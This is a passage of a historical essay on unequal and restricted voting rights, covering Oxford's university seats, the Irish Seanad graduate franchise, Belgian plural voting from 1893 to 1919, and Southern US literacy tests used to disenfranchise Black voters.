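Until 1918 each Oxford elector had two votes, one for each seat, so a united majority could win both. The 1918 Act brought in the single transferable vote, under which electors rank the candidates. With two seats to fill, a candidate needs just over a third of the votes, a number called the quota. Any votes that a winner has beyond the quota pass to those electors' next choices, as do the votes of the weakest candidate, who drops out. Herbert's first election shows how this worked. The quota was 5,081:

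| Candidate | First choices | After Cecil's surplus | After Stocks drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Hugh Cecil (Conservative) | 7,365 | elected | |
| A. P. Herbert (Independent) | 3,390 | 3,864 | 5,206, elected |
| J. L. Stocks (Labour) | 2,683 | 2,776 | out |
| C. R. M. F. Cruttwell (Conservative) | 1,803 | 3,520 | 3,697 |

Herbert would probably have lost under the old rule. Three-quarters of Cecil's surplus went to Cruttwell and about a fifth to Herbert. If all of Cecil's supporters had cast a second vote in those proportions, and Stocks's supporters had divided as they did in the count, Cruttwell would have had about 7,500 votes and Herbert about 6,300. Cruttwell's supporters would also have had second votes, but most of those votes would presumably have gone to Cecil.

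Oxford held five contested general elections under the new method from 1918 to 1929, and two Conservatives won every time. The Liberal classicist Gilbert Murray came closest to taking a seat from them, finishing 69 votes short of the quota in 1924.

Independents could also win without proportional representation. According to Wikipedia's *Combined English Universities (UK Parliament constituency)*, by-elections there used first past the post. A by-election for a single seat cannot produce a proportional result under any system. At Oxford's by-election of 1937, the independent Arthur Salter took just over half the vote against a Conservative and an independent Conservative. London, which elected Graham-Little, never had more than one seat. In 1945 Salter and Herbert faced only a Labour candidate at Oxford and won 78 per cent of first choices between them, so they would have won under almost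 any system.

A change in the voters probably mattered at least as much. Oxford's register nearly tripled between 1918 and 1935, and new electors no longer needed an MA. Hollis argued that this had turned a closed clerical body into an electorate suited to choosing independents. Even so, in 1946 the Conservatives won by-elections for two seats that independents had held, one in the Combined English Universities and one in the Scottish universities.

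### The fight over abolition

Liberal governments tried to end the university vote in 1906 and 1912, but neither bill became law. Bing quoted Sir John Simon, a Liberal minister, who had argued for the second bill. Simon said that a man whose university education makes him more valuable will have his full influence in a democracy anyway, while one whose education makes him crabbed and blind to the problems of his age has no claim to special representation. Simon's first point proves less than he thought, since a defender of the seats could reply that educated people have less influence than their judgement deserves.

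Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government tried to abolish the university seats in 1930. The Spectator's *The University Franchise*, published while the bill was pending, called the plan "a move entirely in the wrong direction", and the government lost in the Commons. MacDonald later broke with Labour and lost his own seat at the general election of 1935. A few weeks later, in 1936, he returned to Parliament as a member for the Scottish universities. Many people criticised him for taking a kind of seat he had wanted to abolish, and the universities for rescuing a politician whom ordinary voters had voted out.

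The next Labour government tried again to abolish the university seats in 1948, and many Conservatives accused it of breaking a promise. At the Speaker's conference of 1944, the Conservatives had agreed to let seven million people who paid no local taxes vote in local elections. In return, as they saw it, Labour had accepted the university seats. Lord Pethick-Lawrence, who had been Labour's leading member at the conference, admitted to a "gentleman's agreement" but said it applied only to the Parliament of the time. Osbert Peake, for the Conservatives, replied that the conference's report had called for legislation after the next election. This suggests that its members expected at least part of the settlement to last, though a broken bargain would not show that graduates deserved an extra vote.

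Winston Churchill, who led the opposition, had voted to abolish the seats before the First World War. He now argued that they no longer belonged to the rich, because three-quarters of students came from the public elementary schools. He said Labour's message to the country was "No brains wanted". Peake pointed out that Labour gave trade unions special weight at its own conference, so it could hardly object in principle to special representation. Hollis made the more practical argument that parties had tightened their control over MPs for sixty years, and Parliament needed a few members who could ignore the whips.

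Ede answered that university electors were ordinary citizens with the same passions as everyone else. Some MPs had suggested letting graduates choose between their university vote and their vote at home, which would have ended their plural voting. Ede thought this would cause confusion for very little benefit, because if half the graduates chose the university, their numbers would entitle them to only two MPs. Morrison, who remembered a working-class boy's chance of reaching university as nearly one in a thousand, welcomed the change in who went there. But he said he would still oppose the seats even if every student came from an elementary school.

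M. F. Titterington, a Labour MP from Bradford, interrupted Anderson to ask what standard made one person's vote worth more than another's. "How is this equation to be measured and what is its formula?" he said. Anderson, who had just defended classifying voters by quality, replied by talking about the unequal sizes of constituencies. He gave no measure of quality beyond the length of voters' education.

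Arthur Woodburn, the Secretary of State for Scotland, asked why the universities had never sent a Labour member to Parliament. Anderson thought their failure to do so was a strong argument for keeping the seats, since it suggested that Labour's policies did not appeal to the more highly educated. The voting record counts against Labour if graduates voted as they did because they understood politics, but against the seats if they did so because most of them came from wealthier families. Choosing between these explanations requires an independent measure of political understanding.

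The bill received royal assent on 30 July 1948, according to History Today's *One Election Too Many*. It also abolished the vote for business premises, which left residence as the only qualification and gave every elector one vote. The university members kept their seats until the dissolution of 1950. Hansard's *HC Deb 19 November 1952 vol 507 cc1861-2* (1952) records that Churchill, back in office, told the Commons he still intended to legislate on the university seats, but not in that session. He never restored them. Queen's University Belfast kept four seats in the Parliament of Northern Ireland until 1969.

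### The Irish Senate

The Irish Free State, which left the United Kingdom in 1922, kept university seats in its lower house, but from 1923 graduates who registered to vote for them could not also vote in a geographical constituency. Ede later dismissed a similar arrangement as confusing. Ireland abolished these seats in the 1930s, and its 1937 constitution created six new ones in the Seanad, the weaker upper house. Politicians choose the other senators, so graduates are the only members of the public who elect any.

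Three of the six seats belonged to the National University of Ireland (NUI) and three to the University of Dublin, whose only college is Trinity. Some of Trinity's undergraduate scholars could vote alongside graduates, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government approve legislation to extend electorate for Seanad university seats*. Graduates of other universities could not vote. In 1979 the Irish people approved a constitutional amendment that allowed the state to include them, but no government passed the necessary law for the next 45 years.

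Tomás Heneghan, a graduate of the University of Limerick, took the state to court. The Law Society of Ireland's *'Landmark' ruling on Seanad university laws* (2023) reports that a legal aid charity, Free Legal Advice Centres, represented him. The question was whether the amendment gave parliament a power to widen the vote or a duty to do so. *How to interpret the Irish Constitution*, a law article on the case, explains that the High Court dismissed his claim in 2021, with one judge holding that the amendment gave only a power. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled by six to one that it imposed a duty. Parliament had to include "one or more" institutions besides the original two, so adding a single university would have been enough.

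The Supreme Court of Ireland struck down the restriction but delayed the effect, because without a valid election law Ireland might have been unable to form a Seanad, and so unable to pass a new law. The state asked for time until July 2027, but the judges gave it until 31 May 2025, according to *Tomás Heneghan v The Minister for Housing, Planning & Local Government* (2023). British graduates excluded from the university seats never had such a remedy, because no British court could overrule an Act of Parliament.

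The new law replaced the two constituencies with a single one for all six seats. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Seanad Electoral (University Members) (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024), an elector must be an Irish citizen, at least eighteen and a graduate of a designated institution. Honorary degrees and qualifications below a bachelor's degree do not count. The state still chooses the institutions. The Irish Times' *Private college graduates to be excluded from extension of Seanad election voting* (2024) reported the minister's view that private colleges such as Griffith College and Dublin Business School were unlikely to qualify, so two people with degrees at the same level could have different voting rights.

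The election of January 2025 still followed the old rules. NUI alone had 112,832 registered electors, of whom about 33,000 voted, according to an estimate in The Irish Times' *Turnout of less than 25% expected among college graduates for Seanad vote* (2025). Those electors had to apply again to be on the new register, which held 62,775 names when it came into force that April, according to *Higher Education (Seanad constituency)*.

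By September 2026 the figure had risen only to 71,850. The Electoral Commission (2026) estimates that between 800,000 and one million graduates are eligible, so at most 9 per cent of them have registered. The register for all six seats is smaller than NUI's old register for three. The commission wants registration to stay open all year, since the online system closes from February to June. It has also asked for a review of the degree requirement, which excludes people with equivalent qualifications. The first general election under the new rules should take place in 2030.

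## Plural voting in Belgium, 1893 to 1919

Belgium gave extra votes to more than a third of its voters at every parliamentary election from 1894 to 1914, whereas the British university seats gave an extra vote to less than 1 per cent of the electorate. The Belgian system was probably the largest trial of anything like Mill's plan. A man could qualify for extra votes by education, by property or as the head of a household, and education mattered much less than the other two.

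### The examination law of 1883

Belgium tried examining voters before it gave some of them extra votes. Lawyers, judges, doctors and clergymen helped elect the congress that wrote the constitution of 1831, whatever tax they paid. The congress then limited the parliamentary vote to men who paid a minimum of direct tax, and changing that rule required a two-thirds majority. But parliament could set the rules for provincial and communal (municipal) elections by ordinary law. In 1870 a Liberal government lowered the local tax requirement for men with three years of secondary schooling. The Liberals lost power that year, and in 1871 the Catholics repealed the law before it was used.

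The Liberals tried again in 1883 with a law that let educated men, known as capacitaires, vote in local elections without paying the tax. Some qualified automatically by holding an office or diploma on an official list, which included members of parliament, local councillors, university graduates and men with a leaving certificate from a public secondary school. Others needed about six years of primary school and then, at eighteen or older, had to pass an examination in writing, arithmetic, geography, Belgian history, civic duties and the outline of public law.

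The government argued that a reading test would not be enough, and it had unusually good evidence from some simple questions that army conscripts had answered in 1882. Of the 4,873 conscripts who could read and write and had spent four to six years at primary school, only 36 per cent knew who governed their commune, 18 per cent knew who made the country's laws, and 7 per cent could name an event from the period of Spanish rule.

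Mill had feared abuse in any examination on history and institutions. The Belgian government thought it could prevent such abuse by publishing the questions in advance and having the examiners draw them by lot. Witnesses could attend, but the public could not, in case candidates stayed away for fear of failing in front of their neighbours.

One deputy proposed deleting the list of offices and diplomas, so that every capacitaire would have to take the examination. The Liberal leader, Walthère Frère-Orban, replied that men in the highest positions would not want to sit an examination to vote. Jules Malou, a Catholic, remarked that a voter would have to pass a test that was not required of the councillor he elected.

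The safeguards seem to have failed. Ten years later, in a debate printed in the Sénat's *Annales parlementaires*, Count Goblet d'Alviella named the examination and the tax on trade licences as the two main sources of electoral fraud. He gave no figures, but he was a Liberal speaking about his own party's law.

### The bargain of 1893

By 1890 workers had their own party, founded in 1885, and were threatening a general strike to win a wider parliamentary vote. Parliament agreed in 1892 to revise the constitution but could not agree on a replacement for the tax rule. Émile Vandervelde and five other socialist deputies later described the deadlock in the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de loi tendant à la revision de divers articles* (1912). Radical Liberals wanted to give the vote to every man, moderate Liberals to men with education, and most Catholics to men who occupied a house of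 a certain value. No group had two-thirds of the seats.

Albert Nyssens, a Catholic deputy, had suggested plural voting in 1890, but according to Vandervelde nobody mentioned it during 23 months of debate. Nyssens formally proposed it on 12 April 1893. By then the Workers' Party had called its general strike, and there was bloodshed in the streets. The Chamber of Representatives adopted his plan on 18 April. That day the Liberal Jules Bara protested that parliament was no longer entirely free, and the Catholic leader Charles Woeste agreed with him. The strike leaders had said that passing the plan would mean civil war, but after it passed they told their followers to return to work.

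The plan succeeded because every group in parliament got part of what it wanted. Vandervelde said the radicals got a vote for every man, the moderate Liberals got extra votes for education, and the Catholics got them for property and households. Only the working class had no part in the bargain, he said, and the extra votes were meant as a safeguard against the workers. Some conservatives disliked the plan too. Paul de Smet de Naeyer abstained because he thought unequal voting would bring about its own end.

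### The rules

Under the *Loi relative à la formation des listes des électeurs*, the electoral law of April 1894, a Belgian man could vote for the Chamber at twenty-five and for the Senate at thirty, if he had lived in the same commune for a year. Voting became compulsory. A man could then qualify for extra votes, up to a total of three:

| Reason | Extra votes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 1 | Aged 35, married or a widower with legitimate descendants, and paying at least 5 francs a year in tax on his home |
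| Property | 1 | Aged 25, and owning land or buildings worth 2,000 francs, or receiving 100 francs a year from government bonds or a savings-bank annuity |
| Education or office | 2 | A higher-education diploma, a certificate for a full upper-secondary course, or a post presumed to require as much education |

Defenders of the system treated all three qualifications as signs of competence. They argued that a man with property had shown he could manage his own affairs, and that the head of a household was used to considering other people's interests. But Nyssens also said that plural voting could not be conservative unless it kept a considerable share of influence for property. Jules de Burlet, interior minister in 1893, later admitted that the household vote began only at thirty-five because middle-class men married later than workers. A lower age would have given many workers a second vote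 before middle-class men got theirs.

The household vote also depended on respectability. Ligy's *Formation des listes des électeurs pour les Chambres législatives* reports that a parliamentary committee voted six to four against counting a divorced man as a widower, on the grounds that divorce destroys the family. A man who was legally separated but still married kept his extra vote. It is hard to see why divorce would make a man a worse judge of politics than separation would.

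Deputies chose proxies that officials could check quickly, even when they knew the proxies were inaccurate. Ligy explained that anyone who owed at least 3 francs 36 centimes in land tax would count as owning 2,000 francs' worth of property. The committee accepted that this rule would misclassify some owners, especially owners of building land, but a proper valuation would have been much more work for local officials.

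### Where the extra votes went

According to the Belgian Sénat's *Suffrage universel pur et simple* (2019), the reform raised the electorate from about 2 per cent of the population to more than 21 per cent. These are the figures historians usually give for the first register:

| Votes per man | Men | Share of men | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853,628 | 62% | 853,628 | 40% |
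| 2 | 293,678 | 21% | 587,356 | 28% |
| 3 | 223,381 | 16% | 670,143 | 32% |
| Total | 1,370,687 | | 2,111,127 | |

*On Behalf of Children?* (De Briey, Héraut and Ottaviani, 2009) gives rounded figures that fit this count: 1.4 million voters, of whom about 20 per cent had two votes and 15 per cent had three.

The 38 per cent of men with extra votes therefore had 60 per cent of all votes, so the system broke Mill's rule that such voters must never be able to outvote everyone else. They had 2.4 votes each on average, enough to outvote the rest once they made up more than 29 per cent of the electorate. The imbalance grew as more men qualified. By 1911, according to the official yearbook that Vandervelde cited, over 41 per cent of men had extra votes and cast just over 63 per cent of the total.

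Education supplied only about a tenth of these extra votes. In 1893 Goblet d'Alviella expected it to supply about 180,000 votes out of nearly two million, and he thought even that was too few. The actual total was smaller. Vandervelde put the number of men who qualified for three votes by education or office at a little over 50,000, which makes about 100,000 extra votes out of about a million. He also reported that one voter in four, or about 420,000 men, had the property vote. That leaves roughly half a million extra votes for heads of households.

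Even these figures overstate the importance of education, since many educated men would have had three votes anyway. A lawyer of forty with a wife and a house already had the maximum, so his degree added nothing. The Liberal deputy Charles Graux had proposed removing the limit of three votes for this reason, but the Chamber refused. The education votes made the most difference to men without families or property, such as young qualified teachers. Moderate Liberals had insisted on these votes, but their Catholic opponents' priests were among the clearest beneficiaries, because they could not marry and would otherwise have had two votes at most.

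### Town and country

The same rules had different effects in different places, as the £10 house rule had in Britain. They favoured villages over cities, and opponents joked that "vote plural" meant "vote rural". Small property was common in villages, while many city families rented rooms and paid no household tax of their own. City voters were more likely to hold diplomas, but too few did to make up the difference.

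Socialist deputies compared neighbouring areas in the Chambre des Représentants' *Proposition de loi relative à la formation des listes des électeurs communaux* (1900). There were 132 votes per 100 voters in Molenbeek, a working-class part of Brussels, and 190 in the nearby canton of Vilvorde. The gap across the country was much smaller, with about 150 votes per 100 voters in communes of 5,000 people or more and 158 in smaller ones, but the larger communes included industrial towns where many workers owned houses. The socialists conceded that so many workers in the coalfields around Mons and Charleroi had extra votes that the system hardly served its conservative purpose there.

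Léon Dupriez, a professor of public law at Louvain, accepted that the cities got fewer votes per head and approved of this. He argued that the suburbs of large towns contained the people least fit for political rights, who would cast the least enlightened and most passionate votes. The socialists asked whether anyone could seriously believe that townspeople were less educated than villagers. Dupriez offered no measure of political understanding independent of the rules he was defending, so his argument was circular. He took the small number of extra votes in a place as a sign that its people deserved few.

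### Drawing up the lists

Each commune's mayor and aldermen decided how many votes every man had. They were party politicians, and Senator Robert warned in the 1893 Sénat debate that party bias would always affect the voter lists. He also expected a trade in false qualifications, with rich men lending savings books to poorer men to give them a second vote. Goblet d'Alviella replied that this would be absurdly expensive, because each false vote would tie up between 2,000 and 3,000 francs, and a thousand would tie up two or three million.

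This answer was incomplete, because a lender could tie up money without spending it. Ligy pointed out that he could pay it into a savings book in a voter's name and register a claim on it for very little, so that he was sure of getting it back. The bill therefore refused the extra vote to anyone who had pledged his savings book as security.

A voter who disagreed with his entry on the list could complain to the commune and then go to the court of appeal. Other people could also ask the court to strike a man off or reduce his votes, so the system could correct false admissions as well as false exclusions. These formal remedies were better than any that British graduates had, but Vandervelde said that most individuals complained too late and that only parties with a good deal of money could check the lists systematically.

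The officials who revised the voter lists came to much the same view. In July 1912 the communal secretaries of the Centre, an industrial district, met to discuss the yearly revision. They counted at least forty points to check, and complained that the appeal courts kept contradicting one another. Voters could seldom produce the right papers. The secretaries' association had members from every party and a rule against discussing politics, but they voted unanimously to ask for one man, one vote.

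### A fourth vote in local elections

Parliament needed a two-thirds majority to change the national voting scale but only an ordinary majority to create one for local elections. In April 1895 the Catholic majority passed local rules that were stricter in almost every respect. Under the *Loi relative à la formation des listes des électeurs communaux*, a man could not vote for his local council until he was thirty and had lived in the commune for three years. To get the household vote, he had to pay 5 francs in tax in a small commune, 10 in a medium-sized one and 15 in a town of 10,000 people or more.

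The law also created a second property vote, for owners of land or buildings with a taxable income of 150 francs, and raised the limit to four votes. A man with a family, a home and enough property could now cast all four without any schooling, while a university degree alone still gave a man only three. The same law abolished the 1883 examination, but men under thirty who had already passed it kept a single vote.

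In their 1900 bill, the socialists asked why a man could judge national affairs at twenty-five but had to wait until thirty to judge those of his village. They argued that the residence rule excluded workers who had to move to find jobs, which explains the rule better than any difference in competence does. France had adopted a three-year residence rule in 1850, and it had removed about three million voters, many of them such workers. The Belgian law did make one concession to workers. In communes of 20,000 people or more, it added four or eight councillors. Workers elected half of them and employers the other half, with one vote each.

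### Dice, influence and scales

Supporters of plural voting usually began by denying that voting was a right. De Briey and colleagues explain that they regarded it as a function citizens carried out for the good of the state. On this view, the state could require ability in voters and could also make voting compulsory. Auguste Beernaert, the Catholic prime minister, objected that an equal right to vote would have to extend to women and children. Later reformers accepted that conclusion for women.

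Ernest Solvay, a chemist, industrialist and Liberal senator, gave the most original speech on the question. He told the Senate on 26 April 1893 that ideally each citizen would have votes in proportion to his ability, but that this was impossible because nobody could search the human soul for "portions of judgement". He proposed universal suffrage as an indirect solution. If completely ignorant people voted, he said, their votes would be like throws of dice, and those for and against would cancel out. In practice, he argued, capable people would persuade the less capable, so universal suffrage would give the capable as much power as a perfect system of graded votes.

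The comparison is sound for real dice. If 900,000 men choose between two parties at random, one party will typically lead by about 950 votes, the square root of 900,000. If another 500,000 men split 51 to 49 for good reasons, their lead is 10,000 votes, and the random votes will almost never overturn it. But random votes cancel out like this only if people choose independently. If a rumour or a landlord makes the 900,000 split 51 to 49 the other way, their lead is 18,000 votes and they decide the election.

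Solvay knew that real voters did not behave like dice. He complained that agitators had so far influenced the masses more than sensible people had, so he did not want universal suffrage at once. He would have preferred to start with a voting age of fifty for men and lower it to twenty-five over about fifteen years. His speech is an odd one to cite in support of plural voting, because he thought nobody could measure competence and wanted to move to equal votes once sensible people had learned to persuade the rest.

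Opponents also cited the influence of capable people, but to argue that the educated did not need extra votes. In the 1900 bill they quoted the French socialist Louis Blanc, who said that men of ability already have as many votes as they can win by speaking and writing. Sir John Simon made the same point about British graduates in 1912. But employers and landlords have influence too, and it may have nothing to do with good judgement.

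Goblet d'Alviella argued that any scale would be rough, and that a rough one was acceptable if it did not let a minority dominate everyone else. He believed the plan passed this test because a sober and persevering married worker could hope for a second vote. The first register showed that men with extra votes were a minority but held most of the votes. He could still have answered that these men belonged to every class and party and would not vote together. Vandervelde admitted that many workers had extra votes, but he pointed out that nearly all the men with one vote were workers and nearly all middle-class men had more.

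Vandervelde also attacked the idea of measurement. The French historian Hippolyte Taine had said that votes should be weighed rather than counted, and Vandervelde asked where the scales were. M. F. Titterington asked Sir John Anderson the same question in the Commons in 1948, and nobody in Belgium had a better answer than Anderson did.

In their 1900 bill, the socialists quoted a different kind of objection from Charles Benoist, a French conservative. He wrote that a government that valued stability could set the scale so that conservative voters won, and the next government could just as sincerely reset it so that reformers won. The constitution protected Belgium's national scale from this, but the local election law of 1895 shows how easily it could happen elsewhere. The socialists also quoted Mill as saying that extra influence for wealth was unacceptable even as a temporary measure, although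 he had in fact allowed that one exception.

### What plural votes did to the results

The Catholics had governed since 1884, and they stayed in power at every election held under plural voting. The table compares the last general election under majority voting for which all the seats were at stake with the first under proportional representation, using figures from the Sénat:

| | 1894 votes | 1894 seats | 1900 votes | 1900 seats |
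|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 53.2% | 68.4% | 48.4% | 57% |
| Liberals | 29.7% | 13.2% | 24.5% | 22% |
| Socialists | 17.1% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 20% |
| Others | | | 4.7% | 1% |

In 1894 a party that won more than half the votes in a district took all of that district's seats. If no party did, the two leading parties went to a second round. This rule gave the Catholics 104 of the 152 seats, though a proportional share would have been about 81. It hurt the Liberals most, because they were often the second or third party. Plural voting can't explain this gap between votes and seats, since the vote percentages already include the extra votes.

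The effect of plural voting itself is harder to find, because officials counted everyone's ballots together. Opponents complained in a later Chambre des Représentants paper that this hid how artificial the official majorities were. But the makeup of the electorate puts some limits on how large the effect could plausibly have been. Men with extra votes were 38 per cent of voters and cast 60 per cent of votes, a difference of 22 points. If the Catholics did 10 points better among them than among men with one vote, plural voting added about 2.2 points to the Catholic share of the vote (10 times 0.22).

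Suppose the Catholics won 60 per cent of the votes of men with extra votes and 43 per cent of the votes of men with only one. That gives them 53 per cent overall, as in 1894. If every man had had one vote, they would have won about 49 per cent. This assumes that men with two votes and men with three supported the Catholics at the same rate. Under majority voting, a shift of four points could have changed the winner in close districts, but it is much smaller than the 15 points that majority voting added to the Catholics' share of seats.

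Liberals and Catholics came to fear that majority voting might give the socialists a majority, and in 1899 Belgium became the first country to adopt proportional representation for its national parliament. The new system was fairer, but the way it turned votes into seats still favoured large parties. As a result, the Catholics won most of the seats in 1900 with less than half the votes.

Plural votes could still decide a close contest. In 1912, in the coastal district of Ostend, Furnes and Dixmude, the Catholic list won 34,912 votes and both seats, while the Liberals won 17,336 votes and none. Under the Belgian method, the Catholics took the second seat because half their total, 17,456, was more than the Liberal total. If 27 men with three votes each had switched from the Catholics to the Liberals, their 81 votes would have been just enough to give the Liberals that seat. The Sénat archives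 contain a complaint that a landlady in Ostend had offered her tenants two francs each, plus a month's free rent if the Catholics won, and one café owner told the police that he would have been stupid to refuse.

Nationwide, the Catholics won 101 of the 186 seats that year. Vandervelde quoted at length from a study of the Belgian system that Joseph Barthélemy, a French professor of constitutional law, had just published. Barthélemy concluded that plural voting very probably helped the Catholics, but only slightly, and did not harm the Liberals. He thought the socialists' complaint was legitimate but exaggerated.

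He nevertheless thought the system endangered any government elected under it. Opponents could call any majority a "plural swindle" and claim that most citizens had voted the other way. Because nobody had counted the ballots separately, the government could not prove them wrong, and an advantage of a few points was enough to cast doubt on every Catholic victory. Bara had warned in 1893 that voters with one vote would be angry if richer men's extra votes decided a result.

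### Strikes and abolition

The Workers' Party never accepted the bargain of 1893, and by 1902 the Liberals had joined it in demanding a revision. About 300,000 workers went on strike that April. The authorities put down the protests with bloodshed, and on 18 April, exactly nine years after adopting plural voting, the Chamber refused to consider abolishing it. Woeste said, however, that many Catholics would consider other solutions, but not equal votes for all.

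The opposition hoped to win the 1912 election but lost ground. Some Catholics took the result as a rejection of universal suffrage. Vandervelde replied that several successful Catholic candidates had promised some form of it, and that voters with extra votes had a personal stake in the question. His bill of November 1912 proposed only that parliament open the constitution to revision. Georges Helleputte, a Catholic, wanted the parties to agree on a new system first, to avoid repeating what happened in 1893, when a plan that nobody had discussed passed at the last moment.

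The Chamber rejected the bill, and in April 1913 several hundred thousand workers went on strike again. This strike was planned well in advance and mostly peaceful. It ended after about ten days, when the government agreed to let a commission on local voting rules also discuss the parliamentary vote. The commission had changed nothing by August 1914, when Germany invaded.

After four years of occupation, hardly anyone would defend giving returning soldiers one vote and their officers three. King Albert formed a government of all three parties in November 1918 and promised equal votes for men. The constitution still prescribed plural voting, and normally a parliament elected under the old rules would have had to change them by a two-thirds majority. The government bypassed this procedure, and in May 1919 parliament passed an ordinary law that gave every man one vote at twenty-one. Belgians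 voted under it on 16 November, and the new parliament amended the constitution to match in 1921.

The Catholics fell from 101 seats in 1912 to 73, and the socialists rose from about 40 to 70. The figures do not support attributing this shift to the end of plural voting. The Catholic share of seats dropped by 15 points. By the earlier calculation, equal votes could have cut the Catholic share of the vote by that much only if support for the party had been nearly 70 points higher among men with extra votes than among men with one. The law of 1919 had also lowered the voting age by four years, the socialists had gained respectability by serving in the wartime government, and a new Flemish nationalist party had taken some Catholic votes.

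The 1919 law also gave the parliamentary vote to a few women, mainly the widows of men killed in the war and the widowed mothers of dead soldiers. A university degree did not entitle a woman to vote for parliament under either the plural system or its replacement. Most Belgian women first voted in a parliamentary election in 1949.

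## How Southern states wrote literacy tests to exclude Black voters, 1890 to 1915

Unlike Belgium's plural voting, which left every man with at least one vote, Southern states in the U.S. used tests of knowledge to take the vote away from Black men who had been voting for a generation. The drafters could not write that purpose into the law because the Fifteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids any state to deny a citizen the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". The amendment leaves states free to set other conditions, so the drafters looked for rules that did not mention race but that Black men would fail and white men would pass or escape.

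Many Black men were still voting when Southern states began writing literacy tests to exclude them. Pildes (2000), in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon*, reports that two-thirds of adult Black men voted in the 1880 presidential election and half still voted in important governors' races in the 1890s. They kept voting long after 1877, when federal troops withdrew from the South and the Democrats, the party of white supremacy there, completed their takeover of the former Confederate states.

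### What Congress foresaw

In *A Mockery in the Name of a Barrier*, Branch traces the idea of a literacy test in Congress to 1864, when senators were debating who should vote in Washington, D.C. Edgar Cowan of Pennsylvania wanted to insert the word "white" into the rule. Lot Morrill of Maine instead proposed requiring voters to read and write "with facility." Because Southern states had banned teaching slaves to read, Morrill's version would also have excluded most of the people who had just escaped slavery.

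Cowan opposed votes for Black men, but in 1866 he also mocked the literacy test. He imagined a Black man appearing before an election board run by one party. If the man supported that party, he would only have to read and write his own name. If he supported the other one, the board would hand him Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum*, a difficult work of philosophy, and tell him to read. The Senate laughed. George Boutwell of Massachusetts had made the same point more seriously that January. He said that his own state, which like Connecticut had adopted a reading test in the 1850s to keep out immigrant voters, applied it fairly. But he doubted that officials in South Carolina or Alabama would ever find that a Black man could read if that meant he could vote.

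When Congress drafted the Fifteenth Amendment in 1869, several Republicans wanted it to ban literacy tests. Senator Willard Warner of Alabama warned that property or intelligence tests could stop nine-tenths of Black men from voting without violating the amendment. Senator Oliver Morton of Indiana put the share at 49 out of 50. Henry Wilson of Massachusetts proposed to forbid exclusion for "race, color, nativity, property, education, or creed", and the Senate passed his version by 39 votes to 16.

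The House rejected the Senate's draft, then passed a version that banned tests of birthplace, property and religion but allowed tests of education. A committee of both houses cut the list of banned tests to race, colour and previous slavery. Supporters of the short list feared that the states would not ratify a longer one, since some wanted to go on excluding immigrants or illiterate workers. *The Nation*, which otherwise liked the Senate's draft, complained that banning education tests would declare intelligence to be "of no importance in politics". Congress left other tests legal, knowing that Southern governments would probably use them to exclude Black voters.

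### South Carolina's eight boxes

In 1882, South Carolina passed an "eight-box" law that put illiterate voters at a disadvantage without testing them. The law provided separate ballot boxes for different offices, and a vote in the wrong box did not count. A man who could not read the labels had to guess or ask for help. Officials could move the boxes around to prevent voters from memorising the order and telling others.

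The law required election managers to read the labels aloud to anyone who asked, so illiterate voters depended on the honesty of officials whom the Democrats had appointed. These officials could guide a white man to the right box and mislead a Black man. A misled voter had no refusal to appeal and might never learn that his ballot was void. The eight-box law was clearly a significant legal measure against Black voters, although Gray and Jenkins (2024) write in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970* that Southern states adopted none between 1877 and 1890.

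The secret ballot could also work as a literacy test. Parties had printed their own ballots, often in a distinctive colour, so a man could vote without reading. Once the state printed a single ballot listing every candidate, he had to read the names to find the ones he wanted. In 1893 Arkansas's secretary of state praised the new ballot because it "neutralizes to a great extent the curse of the Fifteenth Amendment".

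### Mississippi's understanding clause

Mississippi's 1890 constitution required every voter, from 1892, to be able to read any section of it, understand a section read to him, or "give a reasonable interpretation thereof", as the U.S. Supreme Court quoted it in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898). This was the first understanding clause, and it gave men who could not read a second way to qualify. The registrar, the local official who kept the list of voters, chose the section and decided whether the explanation was reasonable. He could therefore pass an illiterate white man and fail an illiterate Black one. Mill had wanted his own test to stop at copying a sentence and doing a sum so that no official would have this kind of choice.

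The test was one of several obstacles to voting. A voter also had to have lived in the state for two years and in his election district for one, which disadvantaged farm workers who moved often, though a minister of religion needed only six months in the district. Voters had to have paid all their taxes for the previous two years by 1 February and be able to prove it. These included a poll tax, a flat charge on each man. State law did not let officials seize property to collect the poll tax, which suggests that raising money was not its main purpose. A man lost his vote if he was convicted of theft, arson, forgery or bigamy, but not if he was convicted of murder.

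In 1896, Mississippi's Supreme Court said that the state's constitutional convention had "swept the field of expedients" to obstruct Black voters. Because the convention could not legally discriminate against the race, the court said, it had discriminated against what the judges considered the race's characteristics. The judges described Black people as landless, migratory and prone to "furtive offences, rather than the robust crimes of the whites". According to a later legal challenge, only one of the 134 delegates was Black, and the convention put the constitution into force without a popular vote.

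According to Pildes, Mississippi had 189,884 registered Black voters just before the convention and 8,615 in 1892, a fall of 95 per cent. White registration also fell, by 43 per cent, from 118,890 to 68,127, but white voters went from a minority of the register to almost nine-tenths of it.

South Carolina followed in 1895. Benjamin Tillman, who led the campaign for its new constitution, told the convention that a literacy requirement could get around "the impassable bulwark which the Fifteenth Amendment throws around the negroes". As a US senator he later described his party's methods: "We stuffed ballot boxes. We shot them. We are not ashamed of it." By 1896 the state had only about 5,500 registered Black voters.

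### Grandfather clauses and the versions that followed

An understanding clause protected illiterate white men only if the registrar was on their side, and they had to take a humiliating oral test in public. In 1898 Louisiana offered them an exemption that did not depend on anyone's judgement. Voters now had to be able to read and write or own property assessed at $300 or more, but a man who registered by September 1898 was exempt if he, his father or his grandfather had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1867. Congress did not require the Southern states to let Black men vote until March 1867, so the January date excluded them from the exemption without mentioning race.

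Other states combined these devices in different ways:

| State and year | Test | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, 1890 | Read any section of the state constitution | Understand or interpret a section read aloud |
| South Carolina, 1895 | Read any section; from 1898, write it too | Until 1898, understand a section read aloud; afterwards, own $300 of property |
| Louisiana, 1898 | Read and write | Own $300 of property; until September 1898, grandfather clause |
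| North Carolina, 1900 | Read and write any section | Until December 1908, grandfather clause |
| Alabama, 1901 | From 1903, read and write | Until 1903, war service, descent from a soldier, or "good character"; afterwards, property |
| Virginia, 1902 | From 1904, apply in one's own handwriting | Until 1904, veterans and their sons, property taxpayers, or understanding a section |
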